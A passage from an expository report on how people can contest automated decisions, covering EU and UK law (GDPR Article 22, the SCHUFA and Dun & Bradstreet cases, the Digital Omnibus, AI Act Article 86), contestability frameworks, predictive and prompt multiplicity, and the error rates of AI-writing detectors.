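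If the court had accepted that argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, claimed to have decided nothing. In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the EU's highest court avoided this outcome by reading the word "decision" broadly. It held that a credit bureau's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on that score to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

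SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions for its scoring, and had to explain the scoring to the people affected. The court seriously doubted that Germany's statute on scoring validly authorised it, but left the German court to decide. The plaintiffs suing Eightfold in California also want to hold an outside supplier responsible for its scores.

The judgment leaves "strongly" undefined. A lender that rejects nearly everyone below a cut-off clearly relies strongly on the score. If a lender rejects 60% of applicants with low scores and 40% of those with high ones, the score has some influence, but it is hard to say that it determined the decision. Credit bureaus therefore have a reason to tell their customers not to rely on the score alone, but this advice would take a score outside Article 22 only if the customers followed it.

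### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the content of an explanation

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice in 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found she wasn't creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

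An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained itself properly. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it considered that the company had done enough, although the company had given her nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after her own score, so that she could check this information.

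The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, gives them a genuine right to an explanation. The main purpose of this right is to let them use the safeguards in Article 22. However complex the system, the controller must explain briefly and plainly the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

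Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. One acceptable method the court suggested is to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

Suppose an operator accepts customers who score 50 or more out of 100, and a rejected applicant scores 44. The scoring company tells her that it recorded her as having lived at her current address for one year, and that three years would have raised her score to 53, enough to be accepted. If she has lived there for four years, she can send her lease and ask for a new decision. The scoring formula would contain the same information, but she would have to find the relevant term, work out the units and recalculate the total.

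This kind of explanation resembles algorithmic recourse, but it can help her contest the decision if the data are wrong. If she really has lived there for only one year, she learns what counted against her but gets no argument that it should not have counted. She also can't tell whether the company chose the most important factor or just a convenient one.

The words "actually applied" require at least that the explanation identify what really produced the output. CK's case shows why this is needed, since the company's account of its method implied a good score, but the operator had acted on a bad one. The Court of Justice held that if this mismatch arose because the company had withheld the profile it prepared for the operator, CK was entitled to see that profile, and the company had to explain how it had reached the result. She could use the general right of access in the same article to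 check her underlying data.

### Trade secrets

Companies often answer requests for an explanation by claiming that their methods are secret. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule, because someone has to weigh the competing rights in each case.

A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would expose other people's data, as the expert's list of comparison scores might. Secrecy cannot justify withholding all information from the person.

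This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the authority has staff who can understand a scoring model and the person is patient. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian federal court and the judgment of February 2025, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, so the practical value of the judgment is that others can now cite it in a letter.

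### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and AI. Its stated aim was to cut compliance costs, and *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. One amendment would have changed Article 22 from a right into a conditional permission. A controller could base a decision solely on automated processing, but only under one of the three existing exceptions. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

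The change in form matters less than the change to the contract exception, because a permission limited to three cases is still a ban in every other case. People would lose a right they could name in court, but the safeguards would remain. On a strict reading of "necessary", a bank could almost never use the contract exception, since it could always hire a loan officer. The Commission wanted to give businesses legal certainty on this point. The objection is that "necessary" would then mean little more than "convenient", and a company could automate refusals without showing that it needed to.

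EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged legislators to reject the whole package. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they objected to a narrower definition of personal data, which would have reduced the reach of the whole regulation, including Article 22.

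The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seemed at first to have dropped the change to Article 22 from its February text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) described the text as a step back from the brink.

It came back in April in a different form. According to an explanatory note from the Council of the European Union, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new draft kept the right and the wording of all three exceptions, and moved the point about contracts into recital 38. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, guide courts but cannot override the articles. In the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recital clarifies that a controller may automate a contract decision even though a person could have made it, but should choose the least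 intrusive method if several automated ones would work equally well.

The Council's compromise therefore leaves the article looking much as it does now but gives companies most of the argument they wanted. Some supporters of the package still thought the governments had retreated too far. Denmark complained in the Council of the European Union's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that "there is not much simplification left" in the drafts as a whole. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, made a similar complaint in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules").

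The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, still contained the compromise on Article 22. The governments settled their final position on 21 October. White does not list automated decisions among the main points, so the June wording may well have survived. Critics concentrated on AI training, which noyb's *AI* (2026) called "digital expropriation". AI training was also the main subject of Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position, and the final negotiations cannot start until it does. EU leaders have asked for a deal by the end of 2026, but the present Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

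A less noticed part of the package could make evidence harder to obtain. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A parent who requests her travel records to win back a benefit arguably has such a purpose. The Council's drafts instead require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. In the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency warned that a lower burden of proof would affect how people exercise their rights and lead to more disputes. Yet the May draft gives an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example of abuse, which an agency could try to use against someone appealing its decision.

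### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of the cases that Article 22 misses. Its Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation from an organisation that based a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

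Because this test omits the word "solely", a job applicant rejected by a manager who had weighed an AI score could use Article 86, even though the manager's involvement meant Article 22 did not apply. But Article 86 gives the applicant a right only to an explanation, not to contest the decision or have it reconsidered. It also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

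Only certain systems are covered. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. It leaves out most content moderation and the systems banks use to detect financial fraud. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Home Office's test for absences of twelve weeks or more would probably fall outside this definition, but the GDPR applies to any kind of automated processing.

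Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It did not change the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so formally the right is already in force. But it also postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. A claimant could argue that Annex III already lists the systems by name, which is reasonable but weaker, because being listed has no legal consequence until the classification rules apply. In practice, people should not count on Article 86 before December 2027.

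Even if a court accepted the claimant's argument, few people would know that they could ask. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them, but that duty is among those postponed. Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

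### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and let ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The general ban on solely automated decisions remains only for those that use sensitive data.

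In all other cases, a UK controller no longer has to fit one of three exceptions. A letting agent in Paris who lets software reject tenants must show that the automation is necessary for a contract, or obtain explicit consent. An agent in London can usually rely on a legitimate business interest, but must still tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

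British law thus leaves most of the work to the misjudged person, who must object after the decision. It protects people better than EU law in one respect, because its safeguards also cover decisions made under a statute, while the EU leaves the safeguards for such decisions to each statute. HMRC's travel-data exercise began before the change. If HMRC started it today and suspended a payment without meaningful human involvement, it would have to tell the parent of the decision and let her contest it.

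### A mass screening that nobody reviews

Suppose the hypothetical agency from earlier, which wrongly flags 99,000 people, is in the EU, and no employee reviews any of its cases. Whether the law protects them depends, as with other kinds of screening, on how the flag affects them and who acts on it.

| What happens | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86, once usable |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops a benefit payment | Covered, with safeguards set by the authorising statute | Covered if the software counts as AI |
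| A lender refuses a loan because of a credit bureau's score | Covered, and the bureau must explain the score if the lender draws strongly on it | Covered if the score comes from AI |
| A manager weighs an AI score and rejects a job applicant | Not covered if the manager has real influence | Covered |
| A bank's fraud detector freezes an account | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A flag puts someone on a list for officials to investigate | Usually not covered | Usually not covered until a decision follows |

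A lack of complaints is no defence for the benefits agency in the first row. If no statute authorises the automated suspensions, they are unlawful from the start, and the data protection authority can demand the agency's records and act on its own initiative. If a statute does authorise them, their lawfulness depends on whether it requires a proper review. A person whose post a platform removes may not be affected significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but has separate complaint rights under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

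People who lose a payment will at least notice the loss, even if they don't know software caused it. The GDPR requires controllers to disclose that they make solely automated decisions, but this disclosure usually appears in a general privacy notice that people see when they hand over their data. The GDPR does not require a separate notice each time the software flags someone. American lenders, by contrast, must send an adverse-action notice to every applicant they refuse.

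Anyone can send an Article 15 request to find out more, and the controller normally has a month to answer. EU and national law can restrict this right to protect important interests such as tax collection, so an agency looking for fraud may be able to withhold part of the answer.

A harm that people can't see is much harder to uncover. If the flag only moves a jobseeker to the bottom of a list, she may receive no letter and lose no payment, so she has no particular reason to send a request. If one in a hundred of the 99,000 wrongly flagged people asked, the agency would receive 990 requests from them, and the other 98,010 would never know there was anything to contest.

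## Evidence that should overturn a judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions but does not say what they must prove. Freiesleben and colleagues answer this by holding institutions to their own standards. A bank that wants to lend to everyone who will repay has a reason to reverse a refusal once the applicant shows that she would have repaid. Most disputes over automated decisions never reach a court, so it helps to argue from something the institution already accepts.

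### Three versions of one decision

The framework compares the decision an institution made with the decisions it should have made. As before, *y* records whether the person did the thing (1) or not (0), *x* and *x̃* are the true and recorded features, *p* and *p̂* are the true and estimated probabilities, and *τ* is the threshold. A decision of 1 flags the person.

- Normatively correct decision: *d⋆ = y*. The institution flags the people who did it and nobody else.
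- Epistemically correct decision: *d(x)* = 1 if *p(x) > τ*, and 0 otherwise. The institution flags everyone whose true probability, given their true features, is above the threshold.
- Actual decision: *d̂(x̃)* = 1 if *p̂(x̃) > τ*, and 0 otherwise. The institution flags people according to its own estimate and its own records.

A flag can be justified by the evidence and still be undeserved, since some people with a high probability of wrongdoing did nothing. An agency may also mix up records and flag someone without justification who, by coincidence, is guilty.

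A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from *d⋆* and epistemically contestable if it differs from *d(x)*. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels for errors that occur in at least one possible case with features similar to the person's.

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what the person did | Overruling evidence |
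| Epistemic contestability | The person's true features do not justify the decision | Wrong data, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The system decides wrongly about some similar case | Counterfactual explanations, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The system's estimate is off for some similar case | LIME |

An inaccurate estimate is the weakest ground for overturning a judgment because the error may not affect any decision. If the threshold for a flag is 80%, a person whose true probability is 85% is flagged whether the model estimates 85% or 95%. Almost every model makes errors like this.

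### What the usual explanations reveal

Counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors are three common ways to explain a model's output. They work by changing the input and checking how the output changes, so they don't require access to the model's internal workings.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have reversed the decision, such as a slightly higher income. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the method partly to help people contest decisions. It can show that a decision conflicts with the common belief that very similar people should get the same result. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records and found that it refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382.

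LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the person's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum, *g(x) = Σ wₖxₖ*, to the results. If the sum fits the model closely, the sign of each weight *wₖ* shows which way that feature pushes the output for people with similar data. For the same German applicant, LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, so asking for more money improved the chance of approval, although most lenders would expect the opposite.

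Anchors searches for a short rule that settles the decision almost regardless of the person's other features. For a simpler model of the same credit data, the rule was that a low checking account status and a loan of more than 31.5 months meant refusal. The rule covered 83 past applicants, and the model refused all of them. Ten of the 83 also met a rule that a loan officer might reasonably hold, that good savings are enough for a loan of that length, so the two rules cannot both be right for those ten.

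### Why an error nearby is not enough

A person's intuition about how a model should behave may be mistaken. For example, similar applicants don't always deserve the same decision. If two applicants are almost identical but one is 17 and the other 18, a bank may lend only to the older one. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even a sound intuition does not identify which decision was wrong. If two similar applicants do deserve the same decision and the model approves only one, it has misjudged one of them. Perhaps the bank should have refused both, although the refused applicant will naturally assume that it should have approved her.

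The proof uses a hypothetical bank. Each applicant has a single feature *x*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals *x*. The bank lends if it estimates the probability at more than 0.5. Its model calculates 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

| *x* | True probability of repayment | Correct decision | Model's estimate | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
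| 0.20 | 0.20 | Refuse | 0.40 | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | Refuse | 0.52 | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Lend | 0.80 | Lend |

The bank refuses an applicant at 0.20 and explains that it would have lent to her at 0.26. She rightly objects that so small a difference should not matter, but refusing her was correct, and the mistake is the loan at 0.26. LIME has the same problem at 0.60. It correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as *x* rises, when it should rise, yet the model makes the right decision for everyone between 0.50 and 0.70.

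This model is wrong about half of all applicants (those between 0.25 and 0.50, and those above 0.75). She still has no case, but the bank ought to know what she found. The German model that preferred larger loans was correct in about 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%. Freiesleben and colleagues had deliberately let it overfit, so it memorised quirks of its training data. A strange explanation is therefore a good reason to review a case, and sometimes to withdraw a model, but it doesn't justify reversing a particular decision.

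### When equally good models disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets its starting point. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured this on American data about reoffending. For 44% of people, some model within 1% of the best accuracy gave the opposite prediction, and one such model alone gave the opposite prediction for 17%. In related data on violent crime, 73% of African-Americans and 37% of white people had conflicting predictions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found the same kind of disagreement about individual patients in medical AI.

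Freiesleben and colleagues turn this disagreement into a lower limit on the chance of error:

*P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{ P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0) }*

Suppose an agency trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 flag a woman and 30 do not. If flagging her is the epistemically correct decision, 30 models are wrong, and if it is not, 70 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her.

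The 30% figure is the chance of error before the agency picks a model. Once it has picked one that flags her, the chance that the flag is wrong could be lower or higher. If she should be flagged, the 70 models that flag her are right and the 30 that don't are wrong. The limit cannot exceed 50%, so multiplicity alone never shows that a flag is probably wrong.

When equally defensible models disagree about a person, luck played a part in the judgment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that a decision is hard to justify on its merits if it depends on which of those models an institution happened to use. Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to tell people how the models split in their case. A 70–30 split seems a strong reason for a human reviewer to look at the file and a weaker one for automatic reversal. The reviewer should also see each model's estimate.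 If all 100 estimates lie close to the threshold, the person is a borderline case. If they are far apart, the training data probably contain little about similar people, and the agency needs more information.

A small sample of models tends to understate the disagreement. If the full range of models would split evenly, the true limit is 50%. An agency that trains only two models will report a limit of zero when they agree and 50% when they disagree. Each happens half the time, so the average reported limit will be 25%.

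Agreement between models does not prove them right either, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They tested a system that sends a case to a human expert when its predictions are unstable. Combining several models left far fewer errors unchecked than relying on one, and added only moderately to the experts' workload. But a hundred models that saw only the nurse's two years of American credit history might all wrongly refuse her.

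### Can the models be made to agree?

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that when two models disagree widely, the disagreement can be used to improve at least one of them. Suppose model A gives a group of 1,000 past borrowers an average default risk of 40%, and model B gives the same group 20%. Although one borrower's true risk can't be observed, the institution can check both averages against the number of borrowers who defaulted. If 220 did, A's average was 18 percentage points too high. Lowering A's estimates for the group by that amount corrects the average and reduces A's mean squared error in the group by 0.18², or about 0.03.

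The institution then looks for another group on which the models disagree and repeats the correction. Each round makes one model more accurate, so the process must eventually end, with the models agreeing about nearly everyone. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried this on five datasets, including the German credit records, and the models' predictions became almost identical.

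An institution whose models disagree about many people has therefore left its work unfinished, and a person in the disputed group can fairly say so. The method requires both sides to accept the same data, and a few people will remain in dispute because it corrects averages over large groups. It also guarantees only agreement, so the models may agree on a wrong prediction. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey among the last 1% and suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, or using whichever prediction favours him. They think this is practical because such cases are rare. At an agency that assesses ten million people, 1% is 100,000 people, and reviewing each case for ten minutes would occupy about ten staff for a year.

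### Wrong data and "what-if" access

A person has a much stronger argument when the institution judged her on wrong data. If she can prove what the correct data are, and the institution's own model reaches a different decision on them, the original decision must be overturned. This argument assumes that the model is right when its data are right, but the institution cannot reject that assumption without casting doubt on the model it uses for everyone else.

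A person disputing a judgment also has to know whether the error changed the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which lets her submit a limited set of alternative inputs and see the model's output for each. The applicant in the scorecard example could enter a clean payment history, see that her score was still too low, and learn that the dispute, though worth winning, would not get her this loan. A parent in Belfast could add her journey home through Dublin and see the twelve-week absence disappear.

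Lenders may object that this would reveal proprietary information, and a competitor with enough answers could copy the model. Capping the number of queries reduces this risk. Freiesleben and colleagues also suggest that the GDPR may already entitle people to this kind of access.

### Facts the model never considered

Sometimes the data are accurate and the model handles them correctly, but it lacks a fact that would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. If *E* stands for the additional features, a value *e* of *E* overrules the decision when *d(x) ≠ d(x, e)*, meaning that adding *e* changes the decision while the threshold stays the same.

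Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. A thousand applicants have the same two-year credit file as the nurse from Manila, and 300 of them would default, so their risk is 30% and the bank is right to refuse them on what it knows. Fifty of the thousand can document twenty years of repayments abroad, and only three of them would default, a risk of 6%. Once the nurse produces her bank statements, the bank must lend to her under its own threshold. It does not have to admit that its model was wrong, and it can go on refusing the other 950, whose risk is about 31%.

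The philosophical basis is the principle of total evidence, which Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947. It holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem that ideal decisions based on more features produce no more errors on average than ideal decisions based on fewer. This is true of the number of errors when the decision threshold is 50%, but it can be false at other thresholds. If new documents raise 100 applicants' risk from 15% to 25%, the bank in the example, whose threshold is 20%, will refuse all of them. It avoids 25 defaults but turns away 75 people who would have repaid, so its errors triple. The decision is still sensible by the bank's own standards, because a 20% threshold treats one default as costing as much as four lost customers. More evidence therefore lowers the cost of errors as the institution measures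 it, though an applicant may measure it differently.

The main difficulty is that the bank probably has no data on borrowers with Philippine bank records. It cannot calculate the 6%, so the nurse has to persuade someone that twenty years of repayments abroad predict repayment in the United States. Reviewers must also allow for applicants sending only the statements that help them. Reading all this takes time, and the principle of total evidence is a good guide only when information takes little effort to gather and use. Some people have no evidence to offer, such as an applicant who will repay because she is about to win the lottery.

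Overruling evidence is often the closest a person can come to showing that a decision was normatively wrong. Students accused of using AI also usually rely on it in their defence, since they may have drafts or a version history that the detector was not given.

### Letting people run their own tests

Huang and Grote would also let people query the model, but to search for more kinds of fault. A refusal has many true counterfactual explanations, and the institution normally decides which one to send. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a doctorate would have got him an interview, without mentioning that being white would have too. Huang and Grote would therefore let each person choose a limited number of test cases.

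The method works best for discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill jobs after a personality test. Behm could have resubmitted his application with a better test score. If the result had changed, he would have known that he was rejected because of the test. He would still have had to show that his illness lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs supported his claim that it was irrelevant. A query about race can be more decisive. If changing only the applicant's race gets him an interview, that may be enough to demand a reversal.

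The query about race shows that the employer relied on something the law forbids. This is an ethical and legal ground for reversal, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. The query does not prove that the applicant would have been good at the job, so it is consistent with the argument that counterfactual explanations fail to show an error in the decision itself.

Testing combinations of protected traits uses up queries quickly. The combinations matter because a model may reject a woman who is not white, still reject her when only her sex or only her race is changed, and accept her when both are changed. Even if each trait has only one alternative value, three traits give seven combinations to test, and five give 31.

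Other faults are harder to find with queries, or impossible:

- Proxies: if the model has no field for race, nobody can change it, although a postcode may have much the same effect.
- Wrong records: a query reveals the error only if the person happens to test the right field.
- Poor fit to the individual: the vegan with thalassemia can learn that his diet drove the prediction, but if the model has no field for his diagnosis, he cannot test whether it matters.

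People may also not know what to ask. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it affected the test. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which one is relevant. A good doctor asks her the right questions, and Huang and Grote propose that case workers with legal and statistical training do the same.

The queries would cost very little, but giving each of the imaginary agency's 194,000 flagged people one hour with a case worker would require about 120 full-time staff for a year. Huang and Grote accept that cost may be a good reason to choose a different arrangement, but they warn against treating counterfactual explanations as a cheap substitute for this kind of help.

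### Where the framework falls short

Freiesleben and colleagues assume an institution that wants to correct its errors. HMRC had incentives not to, so a good argument might not have persuaded it. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

Predictive multiplicity is particularly easy to hide because the institution trains the models being compared. An agency that varied only the random seed might train 100 similar models and report a split of 98 to 2, when a fair sample of reasonable designs would have split 70 to 30. Freiesleben and colleagues want the models drawn at random from all the plausible ones, without regard to the person's data. Someone outside the agency would have to check that this was done.

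The framework also takes the institution's rule as given. A system flagged the government employee on an overseas posting for living abroad. The flag is correct at every level if *y* means "lives abroad", but wrong if *y* means "no longer entitled to the benefit", because the rule exempts overseas postings. He has to win the argument about what *y* means before any of the evidence can help him. The framework doesn't help people who object that the threshold tolerates too many false accusations or that the training data reflect past discrimination, either.

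The multiplicity theorem assumes that the person's data are correct and that the institution has no good reason to think its chosen model better than the others. A bank could fairly reply that its model was slightly more accurate on new cases. It could also reply that its model was easier to explain, which may be a good reason to use the model but does not make its prediction about this applicant more likely to be right. The argument from wrong data, by contrast, depends on the model being reliable. A person who suspects both a bad record and an unstable model should therefore get the record corrected first, then ask what the rival models predict from the corrected version.

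### Rerunning a language model

When the assessor is a language model that reads a file, training 100 alternative models would cost far too much, but rewording the instructions costs almost nothing. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call the resulting disagreement between answers "prompt multiplicity". In their tests, reordering the answer options on a set of medical questions left one model's accuracy at about 35% but changed its answers to about 60% of the questions. They used small, older models that were often guessing, and newer ones appear much steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent model families, including GPT-5.5, gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine of ten moral dilemmas, though that is a small sample.

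Rewording the prompt would not normally meet the theorem's conditions. The inequality holds for any set of prompts, so if 70 of 100 wordings produce a flag and 30 do not, a wording picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. But this applies to the institution's decision only if the wordings are about equally accurate on cases with known answers and the institution had no good reason to prefer the one it used. Nobody has measured the accuracy of wordings that a claimant makes up, and an institution that tested many prompts and kept the best one had a good reason to prefer it. An agency could meet the conditions by validating, say, twenty prompts on the same past cases and treating those that did equally well as interchangeable.

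Rerunning the institution's own prompt with the same model and settings is a cleaner test. If the software picks its words partly at random, the original flag was one random draw, and each rerun is another from the same source. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge which of two responses was better and found that its verdict flipped between 0% and 46% of the time, depending on the question. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changes to a moral dilemma mostly alter the verdict in cases where repeated runs already disagree. Reruns should therefore catch many of the unstable cases.

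A claimant could also reword her statement, but this changes the data rather than the model. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini rewrite consumer complaints about financial firms in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Each model then chose remedies for its own rewrites, and a third system, Jev, chose remedies for both sets. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. With GPT-5-mini, 23% of complaints did not get the same decision in all 36 styles. Some rewrites altered a fact, but decisions still differed among those that passed a check. If two versions state the same facts but get different decisions, at least one decision must be wrong, though the mismatch does not show which, as with the bank's applicants at 0.20 and 0.26.

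A flag that appears on every rerun may still be wrong, because all the runs use the same model and can repeat the same mistake. On questions about popular misconceptions, Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors stayed the same whatever the prompt. Someone wrongly flagged on every run needs a corrected record or a fact that overrules the flag, rather than more reruns.

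## Contesting a judgment about what someone wrote or said

When people contest a judgment about what they wrote or said, the dispute is usually over who wrote the words, what they meant or how seriously to take them. A student accused of submitting an AI-written essay and a visa holder accused of supporting terrorism in a post usually agree with their accusers about what the text says. Documents such as a payslip or passport can't settle these disputes, whereas a parent whose benefit HMRC stopped could win by proving that the record was wrong.

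### Five ways to misjudge an accurate text

The quotation and irony examples below are invented, and the others are real.

- Quotation: a teacher posts a line from an extremist's speech in order to criticise it, and the software treats the line as her own opinion.
- Irony: a student mocks a politician by writing "brilliant, let's jail all the journalists", and the system records support for jailing them.
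- Missing context: TikTok removed a video that warned about a trend of threats aimed at schools, then restored it on appeal. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Own Record Will Not Save You*, points out that the system had correctly seen threats in the video, because threats were its subject.
- Translation: in 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.
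- Changed standard: in March 2026 the US immigration service told officers to weigh certain political posts heavily against green card applicants, including people active in campus protests since 2023.

The construction worker needed only someone who could read Arabic. The teacher and the student need a reviewer who will read the whole thread, and they may still have to persuade that reviewer of what they meant. Someone judged under a changed standard was not misread, so she has to argue about the rule. In all five cases, a record of what the person wrote only confirms what the system assessed, as Illingworth notes about his own case.

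Disputes about authorship are different, because a draft or a version history can be overruling evidence.

### What an AI-writing detector measures

Detectors measure how closely a text resembles the output of language models. An early method, still in use, relies on perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the words easy to predict. If the model gives the *i*-th of *n* words a probability *pᵢ*, based on the words before it, then

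*perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ ]*

Perplexity is lower when the words in a text are more probable. If every word had a probability of 1/8, for example, the perplexity would be 8. Some detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI because language models tend to pick likely words. But people also write predictably, especially in a second language or in a genre full of stock phrases. Other detectors, including Pangram, are trained on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart.

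Whatever the method, someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose a company runs its detector on 10,000 essays from before ChatGPT's release and sets the threshold so that 100 of them score above it. The false-positive rate is then 1%. Raising the threshold until only ten score above it would lower the rate to 0.1%, but the detector would also miss more AI-written essays. Either rate holds only for writing that resembles those 10,000 essays.

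A plagiarism checker can show the source of a copied passage. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) observes that AI detectors can't provide this kind of evidence, so nobody can cross-check their results. An accused writer gets a percentage, with no specific claim to refute.

### How often detectors flag human writing

Concern about bias in AI detectors goes back to a 2023 experiment described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors wrongly labelled more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers used ChatGPT to improve the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so a student could reduce the risk of a false accusation by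 using AI. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, later reported that its results differed significantly between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words.

The two groups in the 2023 experiment differed in age and topic as well as language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this problem in *Style as a Confound* by running 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers and on versions of the same manuscripts that native speakers had revised. The manuscripts came from an editing company where one of the three researchers works.

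On original manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which people almost certainly wrote themselves, the false-positive rates of AI-text detectors were practically 0% for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 88% for RADAR and 100% for Log-rank. Human editing raised LastDE+'s rate from 19.9% to 27.3% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%.

Park and colleagues used publicly available research tools at their default settings, so the 100% figure mainly shows that Log-rank's default threshold is unsuitable for academic prose. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly on this test. The study also had no comparison group of native writers, so it shows that style affects the results but doesn't measure bias against non-native speakers.

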